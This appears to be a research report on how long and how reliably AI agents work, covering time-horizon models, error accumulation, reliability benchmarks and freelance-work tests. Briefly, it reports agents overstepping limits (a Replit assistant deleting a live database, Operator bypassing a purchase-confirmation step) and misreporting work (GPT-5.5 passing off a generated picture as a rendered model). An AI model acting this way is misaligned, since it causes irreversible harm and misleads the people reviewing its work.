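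The figures also apply mainly to software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other kinds of work and found similar exponential growth from very different starting points. Horizons in mathematics were close to those in software, but horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. Models have improved a lot since then, so the ratio may have changed. The method failed altogether on one set of paid freelance projects. Models also did far worse on the few judgment tasks in the November update than on coding. According to Newsroom America, Sayash Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he welcomed METR's move towards more open-ended tests but that much more work was needed.

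How much the gap between measured and real-world horizons matters depends on whether it stays proportionally the same as tasks get longer. Suppose an agent's horizon on real tasks is a tenth of what METR measures. If that ratio holds and horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, agents will reach METR's current figure on real tasks in about a year. But longer projects may rely more on colleagues, unwritten knowledge and changing instructions, which would lower the ratio as horizons grow. METR's comparison of messier and tidier tasks suggests that the ratio is steady, while Naam's comparison with companies' internal data suggests that it is falling.

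## Whether errors accumulate over long tasks

Agents fail more often as tasks get longer, but how much more depends on whether they find and repair their own mistakes. If mistakes go undetected, even a small error rate per step will ruin most long runs. Agents using a proof checker to catch mistakes have assembled a correct proof with tens of thousands of parts.

### A constant chance of failure

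Suppose a task has *H* steps, an agent gets each step right with probability *r*, and one wrong step spoils the result. If the steps are independent, the agent completes the task with probability *r*^*H*. An agent that gets 99% of steps right will complete 37% of 100-step tasks, and one that gets 99.9% right will complete 90%. The second agent will also complete 37% of 1,000-step tasks, so cutting the error rate to a tenth lets an agent handle about ten times as many steps with the same success rate.

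Most tasks don't divide neatly into steps, so Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, measured a task's length by the time it would take a person, as METR does. He assumed that an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of that time. Its success rate then falls exponentially with task length, and the half-life is its 50% horizon, the length at which it succeeds half the time. If *h* is that horizon, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is 2^(−*t*/*h*). Doubling the length therefore squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes half of one-day tasks would complete a quarter of two-day tasks.

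Under this model, the horizon for any success rate *p* is the 50% horizon × ln(*p*)/ln(0.5). The 80% horizon is therefore 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about one-seventieth of it. A model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would have an 80% horizon of 8.7 hours, a 99% horizon of 23 minutes, and a 99.9% horizon of just over two minutes.

Ord found that this curve fitted METR's early results about as well as METR's own curve did, with one adjustable number instead of two. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of smaller tasks, and that agents are not very good at recovering when one of the smaller tasks goes wrong.

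### Comparing the half-life with measured horizons

METR first estimated GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes, a ratio of 0.18. The half-life model predicts a ratio of 0.32, which would make the 80% horizon 44 minutes. For GPT-5 alone, the difference could be chance, since the confidence interval for the 80% horizon in tdko's thread runs from 8 to 65 minutes. But the average ratio across models is also lower than the half-life model predicts. In METR's original tests, each doubling of a task's length multiplied the odds of failure by about 1.8 on average, which puts the 80% horizon at about a fifth of the 50% horizon.

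Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. Its 80% horizon would be 3.9 hours under the half-life model, or 2.2 hours if it had the same ratio of 80% to 50% horizon as GPT-5. The 12-hour figure is too uncertain to show which is closer. Nguyen and Fithian found that a single slope shared by all models predicted METR's results better than a separate slope for each, so much of the variation in this ratio between models is probably noise.

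By February 2026, Ord had concluded in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that his half-life model was probably wrong. A reanalysis of METR's data had allowed the failure rate to change during a task, which makes the chance of success 2^(−(*t*/*h*)^*k*). If *k* is 1, the rate is constant, as in the half-life model. If *k* is below 1, the agent becomes less likely to fail the further it gets. *k* was below 1 for every AI model, typically around 0.6, and was about 0.37 for people. Newer models had lower failure rates throughout a task, but *k* had hardly changed over the years.

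The next table applies three curves to a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours. The last column is for a task ten times that long.

| Assumption | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Chance of completing a 270-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 8.7 hours | 23 minutes | 0.1% |
| METR's curve with its average slope | 5.4 hours | 8 minutes | 12% |
| Falling failure rate (*k* = 0.6) | 4.1 hours | 1.4 minutes | 6% |

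A failure rate that falls during a task improves the outlook for very long tasks but worsens it for short tasks that must be done almost perfectly. The 80% horizons are within about a factor of two, but the 99% horizons differ by a factor of 17. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the falling-rate curve, though Ord slightly prefers the falling-rate curve because he finds it more plausible. He calls horizons at 99% "deeply uncertain", and much useful work needs a success rate at least that high.

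The choice of curve also affects the predicted dates. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months and the shape of the curve doesn't change, the 99% horizon would take about 22 months to reach 27 hours with a constant failure rate and about three years with a falling one.

### Failures that belong to particular tasks

METR's data record whether an agent completed each task, not when it went wrong. The falling failure rate is therefore inferred by comparing short tasks with long ones, and Ord pointed out in 2025 that a mixture of easy and hard tasks could produce the same pattern.

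Suppose an agent's failure rate stays constant throughout each task, but its half-life is one hour on half of the tasks and 16 hours on the other half. Its overall success rate would fall to 80% on tasks of about 40 minutes and 50% on tasks of about three hours. The ratio of those two lengths is 0.22, much closer to what METR measured than the 0.32 that a single half-life would give, although the agent never becomes less likely to fail as it works. By the time tasks are several hours long, nearly all of its successes come from the easier half.

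There is good evidence that agents' results vary this much from task to task. METR reports that GPT-5 either always succeeded or always failed on about two-thirds of the tasks near its horizon. If every attempt had been an independent coin toss, all six attempts would have had the same result on only one task in 32.

*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) cites a similar result from τ-bench, a simulation of customer service. The older model GPT-4o completed 61% of retail tasks on a single attempt, but only 25% on all eight attempts. The paper presents the drop as a sign of unreliability, which would be a problem for a shop using the agent. But if the tasks had been equally hard and the attempts independent, GPT-4o would have completed only 2% of tasks all eight times. Most of the tasks it could do every time must have been much easier for it than the others.

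A long task is more likely than a short one to include something the agent can't do at all, such as reading a badly scanned table, so its success rate falls with task length even if it rarely makes careless mistakes. Retrying won't help, but a person could do that part.

### Noticing mistakes and building on them

The simple model also treats every mistake as permanent. If an agent gets 1% of steps wrong but notices and fixes nine in ten of them, only 0.1% of steps stay wrong. It then completes 90% of 100-step tasks instead of 37%, the same gain as if it had made a tenth as many mistakes.

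People seem to handle long tasks better than agents did in METR's original data. Ord found that the professionals METR timed succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. At a constant failure rate they would have completed 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%. They may have been correcting earlier mistakes, but they also differed in skill. A mixture of stronger and weaker people, like a mixture of tasks, makes success rates fall more slowly as tasks get longer, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

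A mistake that an agent doesn't notice can lead to others. Suppose an agent preparing a sales report reads 03/04 as March 4 when the file means April 3. It puts the sales in the wrong month, calculates growth from the wrong totals and describes a spring slump that never happened. It may carry out every step after the misreading perfectly. The harness also sends the earlier steps back to the model with each new prompt, so the wrong date is part of the input to later decisions.

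Telling the agent to check its work may not help, because the sums are right. In their survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, Chen and colleagues single out the finding that models don't reliably improve their reasoning by reviewing it without outside information. A failed test or an error message provides that information. For the sales report, the agent would need something like a bank statement showing when the money arrived.

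A good check can stop errors from accumulating over a long task. In the Fermat project, agents proved about 29,500 intermediate theorems. If each proof had had a 99.99% chance of being right and nothing had caught the errors, the chance of all of them being right would have been about 5%. Lean rejected wrong proofs as the agents wrote them, so mistakes slowed the work but could not accumulate in the finished proof.

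### Experiments that lengthen the task

METR's tasks differ in many ways besides length. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, varied the number of steps while keeping the kind of task the same. She tested nine models on four artificial tasks, in 10,664 runs. In three of the tasks, the agent followed a series of instructions to update account balances, track a variable, or edit a short string of text. In the fourth, it had to follow a hidden chain of links, using a tool to inspect each point to find the next. This table gives the share of runs in which each of four models reached the end of the chain.

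| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 100% | 47% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |

Across the four kinds of task, the formula *r*^*H* fit the decline better than two alternative curves in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, but it doesn't fit the stronger models in the table very well. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in 87% of runs at 8 steps, so the formula predicts 76% (87% squared) at 16 steps, but the model succeeded in only 13%. All the scores are multiples of one-fifteenth, which suggests only about 15 runs for each, but a drop that large is hard to explain by chance.

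In the longer runs, accuracy per step also fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last third, and agents rarely recovered after a first mistake. Some of this follows from the design, because one wrong edit to the string makes every later version wrong, even if the agent makes the rest correctly. METR's agents could usually run their code and read the error messages, which may be why their failure rate seemed to fall with length while the rate for Mittal's agents rose within a run.

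Mittal also tested whether agents fail because they have too much text to process. For the three instruction-following tasks, she compared a full history with a shortened one that carried forward a summary of the current state. Each doubling of the number of steps cut the odds of success by about 36% with the full history and by half with the shortened one. Harnesses that condense long runs may have the same problem, although a product such as Codex may write better summaries than those used in the experiment.

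These models are a poor guide to current agents. The three commercial ones were GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, all small and old by late 2026. The paper's forecasts for real work are also unreliable. It reports an average accuracy of 61% per step and projects a 42% success rate over eight steps, but 0.61 to the eighth power is 2%. The experiment is better evidence about how agents fail than about how long today's agents can work without failing.

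Khanal and colleagues tested agents on more realistic work. They wrote 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing, divided equally among four lengths, from those that take a person under five minutes to those that take over two hours. Ten open models attempted each task three times in each of two harnesses, which produced 23,392 completed runs. Agents received credit for the parts of a task they got right.

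In software, the average score fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest. In document processing it barely fell, from 0.74 to 0.71. The shortest document tasks included converting a spreadsheet to another format, and the longest included merging five technical specifications into one. Merging takes a person far longer mainly because there is so much to read, whereas an agent can read five documents in five steps. The number of chances an agent has to fail is therefore not proportional to the hours a person would need. Long software tasks, such as converting a large program to a newer version of its language, have more parts that depend on one another.

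Khanal and colleagues also looked for what they call meltdowns, in which an agent stops making sensible progress and starts repeating itself, contradicting what it has read or making up the output of its tools. Up to 19% of the strongest models' runs contained a meltdown. Weaker models had fewer, which the researchers attribute to the stronger models' more ambitious plans. Their detector flags a run when the variety of tools the agent uses increases suddenly over five calls, so it may also flag an agent that had good reason to change its approach.

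One of the two harnesses gave agents a memory of earlier events, and it didn't improve long-task scores for any of the ten models. The shared record in the Fermat project did turn a failing effort into a successful one, but it held statements and proofs that Lean had checked. A memory that stores an agent's unchecked conclusions can also preserve its mistakes.

### Measuring reliability apart from accuracy

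A company can't tell from an average score whether an agent will do the same thing tomorrow. Rabanser and colleagues therefore measured consistency, robustness, predictability and safety separately, using 12 measures in all. They used two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 tasks that require browsing the web and working with files. They used 26 airline tasks from τ-bench and left out 24 others that an earlier team had found faulty.

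| Dimension | How they measured it | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Ran each task five times and compared the results, actions and costs | Low for all models; agents chose similar kinds of action each time but in a different order |
| Robustness | Made tools fail, changed data formats and reworded instructions, then compared success rates with normal conditions | Most models coped with faults and new formats, but rewording still affected many |
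| Predictability | Asked agents how confident they were and compared the answers with the results | Confidence now matches average success better, but on GAIA it separates successes from failures no better than before |
| Safety | Had a language model look for broken rules and rate the harm | Far fewer violations by the newest models; wrong charges and refunds were the most common |

To measure how consistent an agent's results were, they calculated (2*p* − 1)² for each task, where *p* is the share of runs that succeeded, and averaged this over all tasks. With five runs, a task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds four times, and 0.04 if it succeeds three times. The measure is deliberately separate from accuracy, so an agent that fails every run of every task still scores 1.

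Rabanser and colleagues average the first three dimensions into an overall reliability score. They leave safety out because an average could hide a rare disaster. Over two years of model releases, this score rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, although accuracy improved a lot on both. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest this is because larger models can solve a problem in more ways and don't always use the same one.

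Consistency may still rise as models improve. An agent with an average success rate of *a* can't score below (2*a* − 1)² on consistency of results. The minimum is 0.04 at a 60% success rate, 0.64 at 90%, and 0.96 at 99%. An agent can therefore improve a lot in the middle of the range without becoming more consistent, but it can't get close to 100% without doing so. The newest models in the study were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and developers have since released stronger ones, including GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.2. These newer models must be highly consistent on tasks they almost always complete.

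High accuracy doesn't guarantee high scores on the other dimensions in the same way. An agent that is right 99% of the time could be just as confident about the remaining 1%, so its confidence wouldn't help a reviewer find the failures. The trend on GAIA is worrying in this respect, because some of the latest models were worse than earlier ones at telling their successes from their failures.

Faulty tests can also make agents look unreliable. Agents seemed much more overconfident on the full set of 50 airline tasks than on the 26 sound ones. If the answer key is wrong, an agent that solves the task and says so is marked down for both its answer and its confidence.

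### Rare mistakes that do serious damage

According to Rabanser and colleagues, the Replit assistant that deleted a live database had seemed capable in internal tests. So had OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent that made a purchase its user hadn't authorised and bypassed the step where the user was supposed to confirm it. A benchmark would count each incident as one failed task, just as it would count a report in the wrong format.

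Such failures add up over many tasks as well as within one. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a year and each action has a one-in-a-million chance of destroying something important. The chance of at least one accident in a year is 63%. If the rate is one in 100,000, the company should expect ten accidents a year.

Ordinary benchmarks are too small to measure how often rare disasters happen. To be 95% confident that fewer than one run in 10,000 ends in disaster, a tester would need about 30,000 independent runs without a disaster. Running 26 airline tasks five times each gives 130 runs, which could rule out only rates above about 2% even if none ended in disaster. The US aviation regulator's target is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, and no agent has a record long enough to compare with that.

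Companies can reduce the damage from errors without making the model more accurate. They can deny an agent permission to delete live data, and they can keep recent backups so that losing a database means losing only a few hours of work. Payments and messages to customers are harder to reverse. A company can require approval before an agent sends them, but then someone has to be available whenever the agent reaches that step, and has to read what they are approving.

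## Whether agents produce work that a client would accept

In a collection of real freelance projects, judges now rate the best agent's work at least as good as the professional's about 40% of the time, up from 2.5% in October 2025. Scores on other tests of professional work range from 24% to 74%, partly because the tests cover different kinds of work and set different standards for a pass.

### How the Remote Labor Index works

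A program can score most of METR's long tasks, but the Remote Labor Index consists largely of work that someone has to look at or listen to, such as animated adverts, floor plans and product designs. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built the index (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Remote Labor Index*). They recruited 358 experienced freelancers on the marketplace Upwork and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. After adding some projects from elsewhere and discarding unsuitable ones, they had 240 projects. Each consists of a brief, any files needed to do the job, and the professional's finished work.

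The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few took over 100 hours or cost more than $10,000, which raises the averages to 28.9 hours and $633. Altogether, the projects took over 6,000 hours of work worth about $144,000.

An agent gets the brief and the files and must deliver a finished result without asking questions. Three judges then compare it with the professional's work and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. They rate it worse, as good or better, and the majority decides. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. If the professional's version has a small flaw, the judges forgive a similar flaw in the agent's. The researchers had first tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could meet every item and still look amateurish.

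The judges agreed 94.4% of the time, but nearly all the agents' work was bad, and two judges who each accepted a random 3% of it would also agree 94% of the time. It is more reassuring that the researchers rechecked every result the judges had accepted and found no wrongly rejected work in the 50 random comparisons they re-examined. They expected agreement to fall as agents improved and the decisions became closer.

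The choice of projects affects the score in both directions. The researchers left out tutoring, project management and other work that requires dealing with clients or colleagues, which would probably be harder for agents. But they also left out content writing, because AI could already do many of those projects. The automation rate therefore does not estimate the share of all freelance work that agents can do.

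### From 6 projects to 99

This table gives the best score at four points in time. The last column converts each percentage into a number of projects.

| Date | Best agent | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 10 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

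Many early failures were crude. Across roughly 400 evaluations in 2025, 36% of the agents' results were incomplete and 18% included corrupt or unusable files. Some videos lasted eight seconds when the client wanted eight minutes. The agents succeeded mainly at sound editing, image generation, report writing and interactive charts. Manus completed 2.5% of the projects, but these made up only 1.2% of the total value, so it succeeded mostly on cheaper jobs.

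The July scores come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, which also lists Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. Early news reports gave Fable 5 a score of 16.1%. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *AI打工大排行* (2026) that US export controls had interrupted the test after 218 of 240 projects. Even if Fable 5 had failed the remaining 22, it would have scored 14.6%.

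The November figure is from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, which also lists 17.9% for Fable 5.1, 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra. With only 240 projects, chance could move a score of 41% by about six points in either direction, which is far too little to explain the lead over the other three models.

### How much of the increase came from the models

The researchers also gave the July agents much more to work with than the first ones had.

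| | October 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit | Usually one hour | 24 hours |
| Spending per project | $2.34 on average, never over $30 | Up to $50, or $150 for Fable 5 |
| Software | Little specialist software installed | More than 30 professional programs, and a powerful graphics processor where needed |
| Harness | Manus and ChatGPT agent as sold; general-purpose harnesses for the rest | Claude Code or Codex, with a tool for operating a desktop |
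| Review | No separate reviewer | A second agent criticises the work |

The second agent, or critic, opens the files, takes screenshots and compares the work with the brief as a demanding client might. The first agent then revises until the critic approves the work or the budget runs out. The Center for AI Safety added the critic because agents tend to overrate their own work. It reports that this improved results, but doesn't say by how much.

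More time and software weren't enough on their own. Brand and Burnham report that the team had made both improvements before it tested Claude Opus 4.5, which still scored only about 4%. The other changes may have helped more. Opus 4.6 completed 10 projects before July, and Opus 4.8 completed 20 in the July setup. Even if the setup accounts for the whole difference, it added 10 projects, and Fable 5 completed another 18 in the same setup.

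Fable 5's larger budget probably explains little of its lead over Opus 4.8. The budget was three times as large, but Fable 5 also costs more per token, and the researchers set both budgets high enough that most projects would finish within them.

The best comparison for November is between Fable 5.1, at 17.9%, and Fable 5.2, at 41.3%. If Anthropic tested them in similar setups, the change in model accounts for most of November's increase, which is the largest so far. It is harder to say how much a setup would help a weaker model, since a critic that can't spot amateurish work won't help much. Better models and better setups probably reinforce each other.

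Extra spending also reduces the saving for the client. If every attempt by Fable 5 had used its full $150, each acceptable result would have cost about $950, more than the professionals' average price of $633. The actual cost was lower because most attempts cost less than the limit. With the same limit and a success rate of 41.3%, each acceptable result would cost at most $363, excluding the cost of paying a person to check which results are acceptable.

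### A ring that fell short

One client had an engagement ring with a rectangular, emerald-cut stone and wanted to see it with a marquise-cut stone, a narrow oval with pointed ends. The client asked for a 3D model of the new ring and realistic images of it in rose gold and yellow gold. The agent received a photograph of the existing ring and a table of its specifications.

To do the job, an agent has to build a 3D model of a real object from a photograph and some measurements, change the stone, and redesign the metal that holds it. It then has to produce images that match the model. Any mistake in the model would carry over into the images, and no test would catch it.

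Fable 5 got much further than earlier agents. Its ring looked good at first glance, but on closer inspection the Center for AI Safety found it unprofessional, citing its "low-effort rounded prong design". Prongs are the small claws that hold the stone, and their shape affects more than the ring's appearance. Jewellers often use V-shaped prongs at the tips of a marquise because the points chip easily. A client who looked only at the pictures might not notice the problem until a jeweller tried to make the ring.

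GPT-5.5 failed in a more troubling way on an architecture project. The client wanted a floor plan and realistic images of a redesigned bathroom. The agent's 3D model was malformed and had no surface textures, so it used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom instead of rendering the model. A person had to open the 3D file to discover this. The researchers also tested an AI judge, but it overrated the newest agents' work and could not be relied on to catch the substitution.

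Both results look better than they are, whereas the corrupt files and eight-second videos of 2025 were easy to spot as failures. Agents no longer make many of the mistakes that anyone would notice, and the remaining ones take more expertise to see.

### Longer projects were not harder

METR's time horizons depend on agents failing more often as tasks get longer. The Center for AI Safety looked for the same pattern in the freelance projects, using the hours the professionals reported. It found that success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer.

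According to the center, the kind of work matters more than how long it takes a person. Transcribing a piece of music or playtesting a video game can be quick for a skilled person, but current agents can't do either. They can finish in minutes some digital art and programming tasks that would take a person hours.

A time horizon means little when success barely depends on task length. On METR's tasks, each doubling of length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8 on average. Suppose it multiplied them by only 1.07, and an agent completed 41.3% of projects lasting 11.5 hours. METR's formula would put the agent's 50% horizon at about 20 minutes. If its success rate on those projects rose to 58.7%, its horizon would increase to about 420 hours, or more than ten working weeks. With METR's usual slope, the same improvement would increase the horizon from 7.6 hours to 17.4.

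A 27-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that an agent can do most freelance jobs that take less than 27 hours. If METR's curve applied to these projects and its slope, *β*, were 1, an agent with that horizon would complete about 70% of the projects of median length. The best measured rate across all the projects is 41.3%. A project also isn't safe from automation just because it takes a person three weeks.

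Length may still matter despite this finding. A long animation may be harder for an agent than a short one, even if animations as a group are easier than music transcription. Mixing many kinds of work can hide the effect, and errors in the reported hours would hide it further. The July results also included few successes to analyze, since even Fable 5 had succeeded on only 38 projects, and the center acknowledges that the pattern may change as models improve. When Khanal and colleagues separated types of work, they found that scores fell steeply with length in software but hardly at all in document processing.

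The things an agent has to perceive and the programs it has to operate are probably useful guides to which freelance jobs agents will do next. In 2025, many failures came from agents that couldn't check their own visual or interactive work, particularly in architecture, game development and web development.

### Three other tests of professional work

GDPval, APEX-Agents and Agents' Last Exam are also meant to measure useful work, but they use different tasks and judges. Developers have released stronger models since the dates of the three older scores in the table.

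| Test | Source of the tasks | Time for a person | Who judges | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | Mostly past freelance projects | 29 hours on average | Three people, by comparison with a professional's work | 41.3% (November 2026) |
| GDPval | Written by experts in 44 occupations | 7 hours on average | Experts, by comparison with a professional's work | 74% (February 2026) |
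| APEX-Agents | Written by bankers, consultants and lawyers | 2 hours on average | An AI model with a list of required facts | 30% (February 2026) |
| Agents' Last Exam | Experts' own past projects | Hours to weeks | Mostly a program | 24% (June 2026) |

GDPval has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment company has to prepare a customer quote as a spreadsheet. In another, a government employee has to reply by email to an enquiry about a savings plan. The experts don't know which version came from the agent, according to *ShellBench* (2026), a paper on agents in everyday tasks. GPT-5.2 Pro's 74% consists of 60% wins and 14% ties.

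GPT-5.2 scored 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index, while a slightly less powerful setting of the same model scored 71% on GDPval. People compared the agent's work with a professional's in both tests, so the method of judging can't explain most of the difference. The type of work is the more likely cause. GDPval tasks mostly involve research and writing, with results in ordinary office files, whereas most freelance projects in the index involve images, video, sound or 3D models. The harness probably contributed too. Brand and Burnham point out that little is known about how GDPval's experts made their choices. A tidy report might win the comparison even if a customer who needed to act on it would find it inadequate.

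*APEX-Agents* (2026) describes a more elaborate way of making tasks. Professionals worked on projects in teams, taking on roles such as partner and associate. The files from these projects form 33 simulated workplaces, in which agents attempt 480 tasks, such as estimating how much a company's shareholders would receive if it became a property trust. About 90% of the tasks require only a written answer. The designers used AI to help make the tasks harder, so a score of 30% doesn't mean that agents can do 30% of what bankers and lawyers do. Brand and Burnham also suspect that the test underrates agents, because they have to choose among 79 unfamiliar tools in its harness when they could probably do much of the work with ordinary code.

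*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) has the widest coverage, with 1,490 tasks from more than 250 experts in 55 fields, from manufacturing to law. About 90% of the tasks are private so that developers can't train models on them. A program scores most of the results, and the work must often meet a basic requirement before it receives any credit. For example, instructions for a cutting machine score zero if they would make the tool collide with something, however accurate the finished part would have been.

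The best agent, GPT-5.5 in Codex, earned full marks on 24% of the public tasks. On the easiest group, it averaged 65% of the available credit but earned full marks on only 38% of tasks, so much of its work was partly right. No agent earned full marks on more than one of the 38 tasks in the hardest group.

About three quarters of the failures by one agent, Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, came from misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach. Sun and colleagues attribute this mainly to a lack of specialist knowledge. Agents often wrote their own quick program where an expert would have used the profession's standard software. These failures differ from the small slips that accumulate in the half-life model, and retrying the same approach wouldn't fix them.

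Claude Fable 5 scored two and a half times as much as GPT-5.5 on the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, but slightly less than GPT-5.5 on Agents' Last Exam, at 22%. The Remote Labor Index gave agents a critic and 24 hours, while Agents' Last Exam stopped them after five hours. Agents' Last Exam also accepts only tasks whose results can be checked against fixed criteria. Sun and colleagues consider "Design an RPG game with monsters" unsuitable, for example, and prefer a task in which the agent has to reproduce an existing game. This makes scoring fairer, but it leaves out inventing a game that players enjoy, which is a large part of a designer's job.

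### Whether a high score would mean an automated job

Brand and Burnham, who reviewed the first three tests for the research group Epoch AI, doubt that even near-perfect scores would mean that agents could replace a designer or a lawyer. Before an agent starts a task, somebody has decided what the job is, written a complete brief and collected the files, and the agent works without a client or colleagues.

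They compare the tests with SWE-bench Verified, which covers a narrow part of a programmer's work. Agents that did well on it changed programming without taking over the whole job. If something similar happened to designers and analysts, they would spend less time producing work and more time planning, delegating and checking it.

Mazeika and colleagues accept a version of this objection. They write that an AI could complete every project in the Remote Labor Index and still do worse than people at the kinds of work they excluded. Sun and colleagues are more optimistic about their own test, and think agents that pass it would be ready for real industrial use. Their tasks come from real projects, but experts refined each description until it specified the files, the software and the expected result, so Brand and Burnham's objection applies to this test too.

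The lack of a client also makes the tests harder in one respect, because a real freelancer can send a draft and get comments. If the ring's owner had asked for different prongs, Fable 5 might well have corrected them, but the automation rate counts that project as a failure.

Newer tests add some of what is missing. *ShellBench* describes AutomationBench, which puts agents in simulated business software with misleading records and company rules to follow. The best score Anthropic lists is 53.9%, by Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. This is encouraging, but the tasks are still fixed workflows with a known correct outcome.

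Epoch has also tested six models on tasks from its own work. As Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, none of them met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. They included Fable 5.2, which equals or beats freelancers on 41.3% of the projects in the index. The result is what one would expect from Brand and Burnham's argument, though one research group's work is a small sample, and a client buying a logo may be easier to satisfy than an employer.

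People who expect rapid automation can reply that the speed of improvement matters more than the current level. The Center for AI Safety made this point when the best score was 15.8%. It acknowledged that agents still fell short on most projects, but stressed that the best score had risen from 2.5% in less than a year, which it said showed how quickly the automation of remote work was advancing. The best score more than doubled in the next four months.

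A percentage can't keep doubling, so the odds of success are a better basis for extrapolation. The odds were about 1 to 39 in October 2025 and about 7 to 10 in November 2026, which means they doubled about every 2.6 months. If that pace continued, the best agent would complete nearly 80% of the projects by May 2027. Growth may slow, because part of it came from longer time limits and other changes that can't be repeated to the same effect, and because the remaining projects may be the hardest. Even if the odds took twice as long to double, the best agent would complete more than 60% of the projects by then.

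The reply is strong against anyone who thinks agents will stay bad at commissioned work, but weaker against Brand and Burnham, because fast improvement on tasks with complete briefs doesn't show how fast agents are improving at working without one. GDPval is a precedent, since agents matched or beat professionals on most of its tasks by February, yet the Federal Reserve economists found only a small effect on productivity. Slow adoption may be one reason, and another may be that the test covered the easier part of those occupations.

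## What it costs to check an agent's work

An agent saves time overall only if its good work saves more time than people spend describing tasks and checking results. With the agents of 2025, checking often took up most of the time saved. AI reviewers can now do part of the checking, but they still accept a lot of work that a person would reject.

### When delegation saves time

Suppose a task takes a person *T* hours. Delegating it takes *s* hours to specify and *v* hours to check. The agent succeeds with probability *p*, and if it fails, the person does the whole task again. The expected time is *s* + *v* + (1 − *p*)*T*, so delegation saves time if

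*pT* > *s* + *v*

Suppose a report takes a person three hours to write and 15 minutes to describe to an agent, which gets it right half the time. If the person can check the agent's report in half an hour, the expected time is 0.25 + 0.5 + 1.5 = 2.25 hours, where the 1.5 reflects a 50% chance of having to write the report themselves. Delegating then saves 0.75 hours. If checking takes an hour and a half, perhaps because someone has to trace every figure to its source, the expected time is 3.25 hours, and delegating loses 0.25 hours even though the agent is just as accurate.

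Even an agent that never failed would leave the person with *s* + *v* hours of work, so the largest possible speed-up is *T*/(*s* + *v*). For the report, the limit is 4 times with the quick check and 1.7 times with the slow one. A better model raises this limit only if its work is easier to check or it needs less explanation.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) measured some of these quantities for 220 professional tasks. The tasks took experts 404 minutes on average, and reviewing an agent's version took 109 minutes. An agent therefore had to succeed on more than 27% of tasks to save time, even if specifying them took no time.

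| Model | Share of tasks on which experts preferred its work | Model's speed compared with an expert's | Expert's speed after reviewing the work and redoing failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 times | 0.87 times |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 times | 1.02 times |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 times | 1.08 times |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 times | 1.12 times |

GPT-5 worked 90 times as fast as the experts, but using it would have made them only 12% faster, saving 44 minutes per task. They would lose that saving if writing the request took 44 minutes or more. By the same formula, an equally fast agent that always succeeded would make the experts about 3.6 times as fast.

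Retrying is also less useful when a person has to check every attempt. With unlimited attempts, GPT-5 would make the experts 1.39 times as fast, but GPT-4o would slow them to 0.46 times their normal speed, because they would spend more than twice as long reviewing bad work as it would take to do the task themselves.

These estimates are strict, because they count a failure whenever the expert didn't prefer the model's version. Other experts reviewed the GPT-5 work that had lost these comparisons and rated only about 29% of it bad or catastrophic. Most of the rest was usable but weaker than the professional's. If the experts had accepted everything usable, they would have redone at most 18% of the tasks and worked about 2.2 times as fast, which makes the same agent roughly twice as valuable to a less demanding client.

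### Failures that the check misses

The formula so far assumes that checking catches every failure. Let *d* be the share of failures it catches, and let *L* be the total cost, in hours, of one that nobody notices in time. The expected saving is then

*pT* − *s* − *v* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)(*L* − *T*)

If the half-hour check catches 80% of failures, one report in ten goes out with a failure in it. If each of these failures wastes ten hours, the saving from delegating a report falls from 45 minutes to three, on average. If each wastes 20 hours, delegating loses almost an hour per report.

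Some failures cost far more than that. The experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing work as catastrophic, a category that includes giving a wrong diagnosis or insulting a customer. These failures made up fewer than two in a hundred of all tasks, but Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates of time and money saved leave out the cost of such mistakes.

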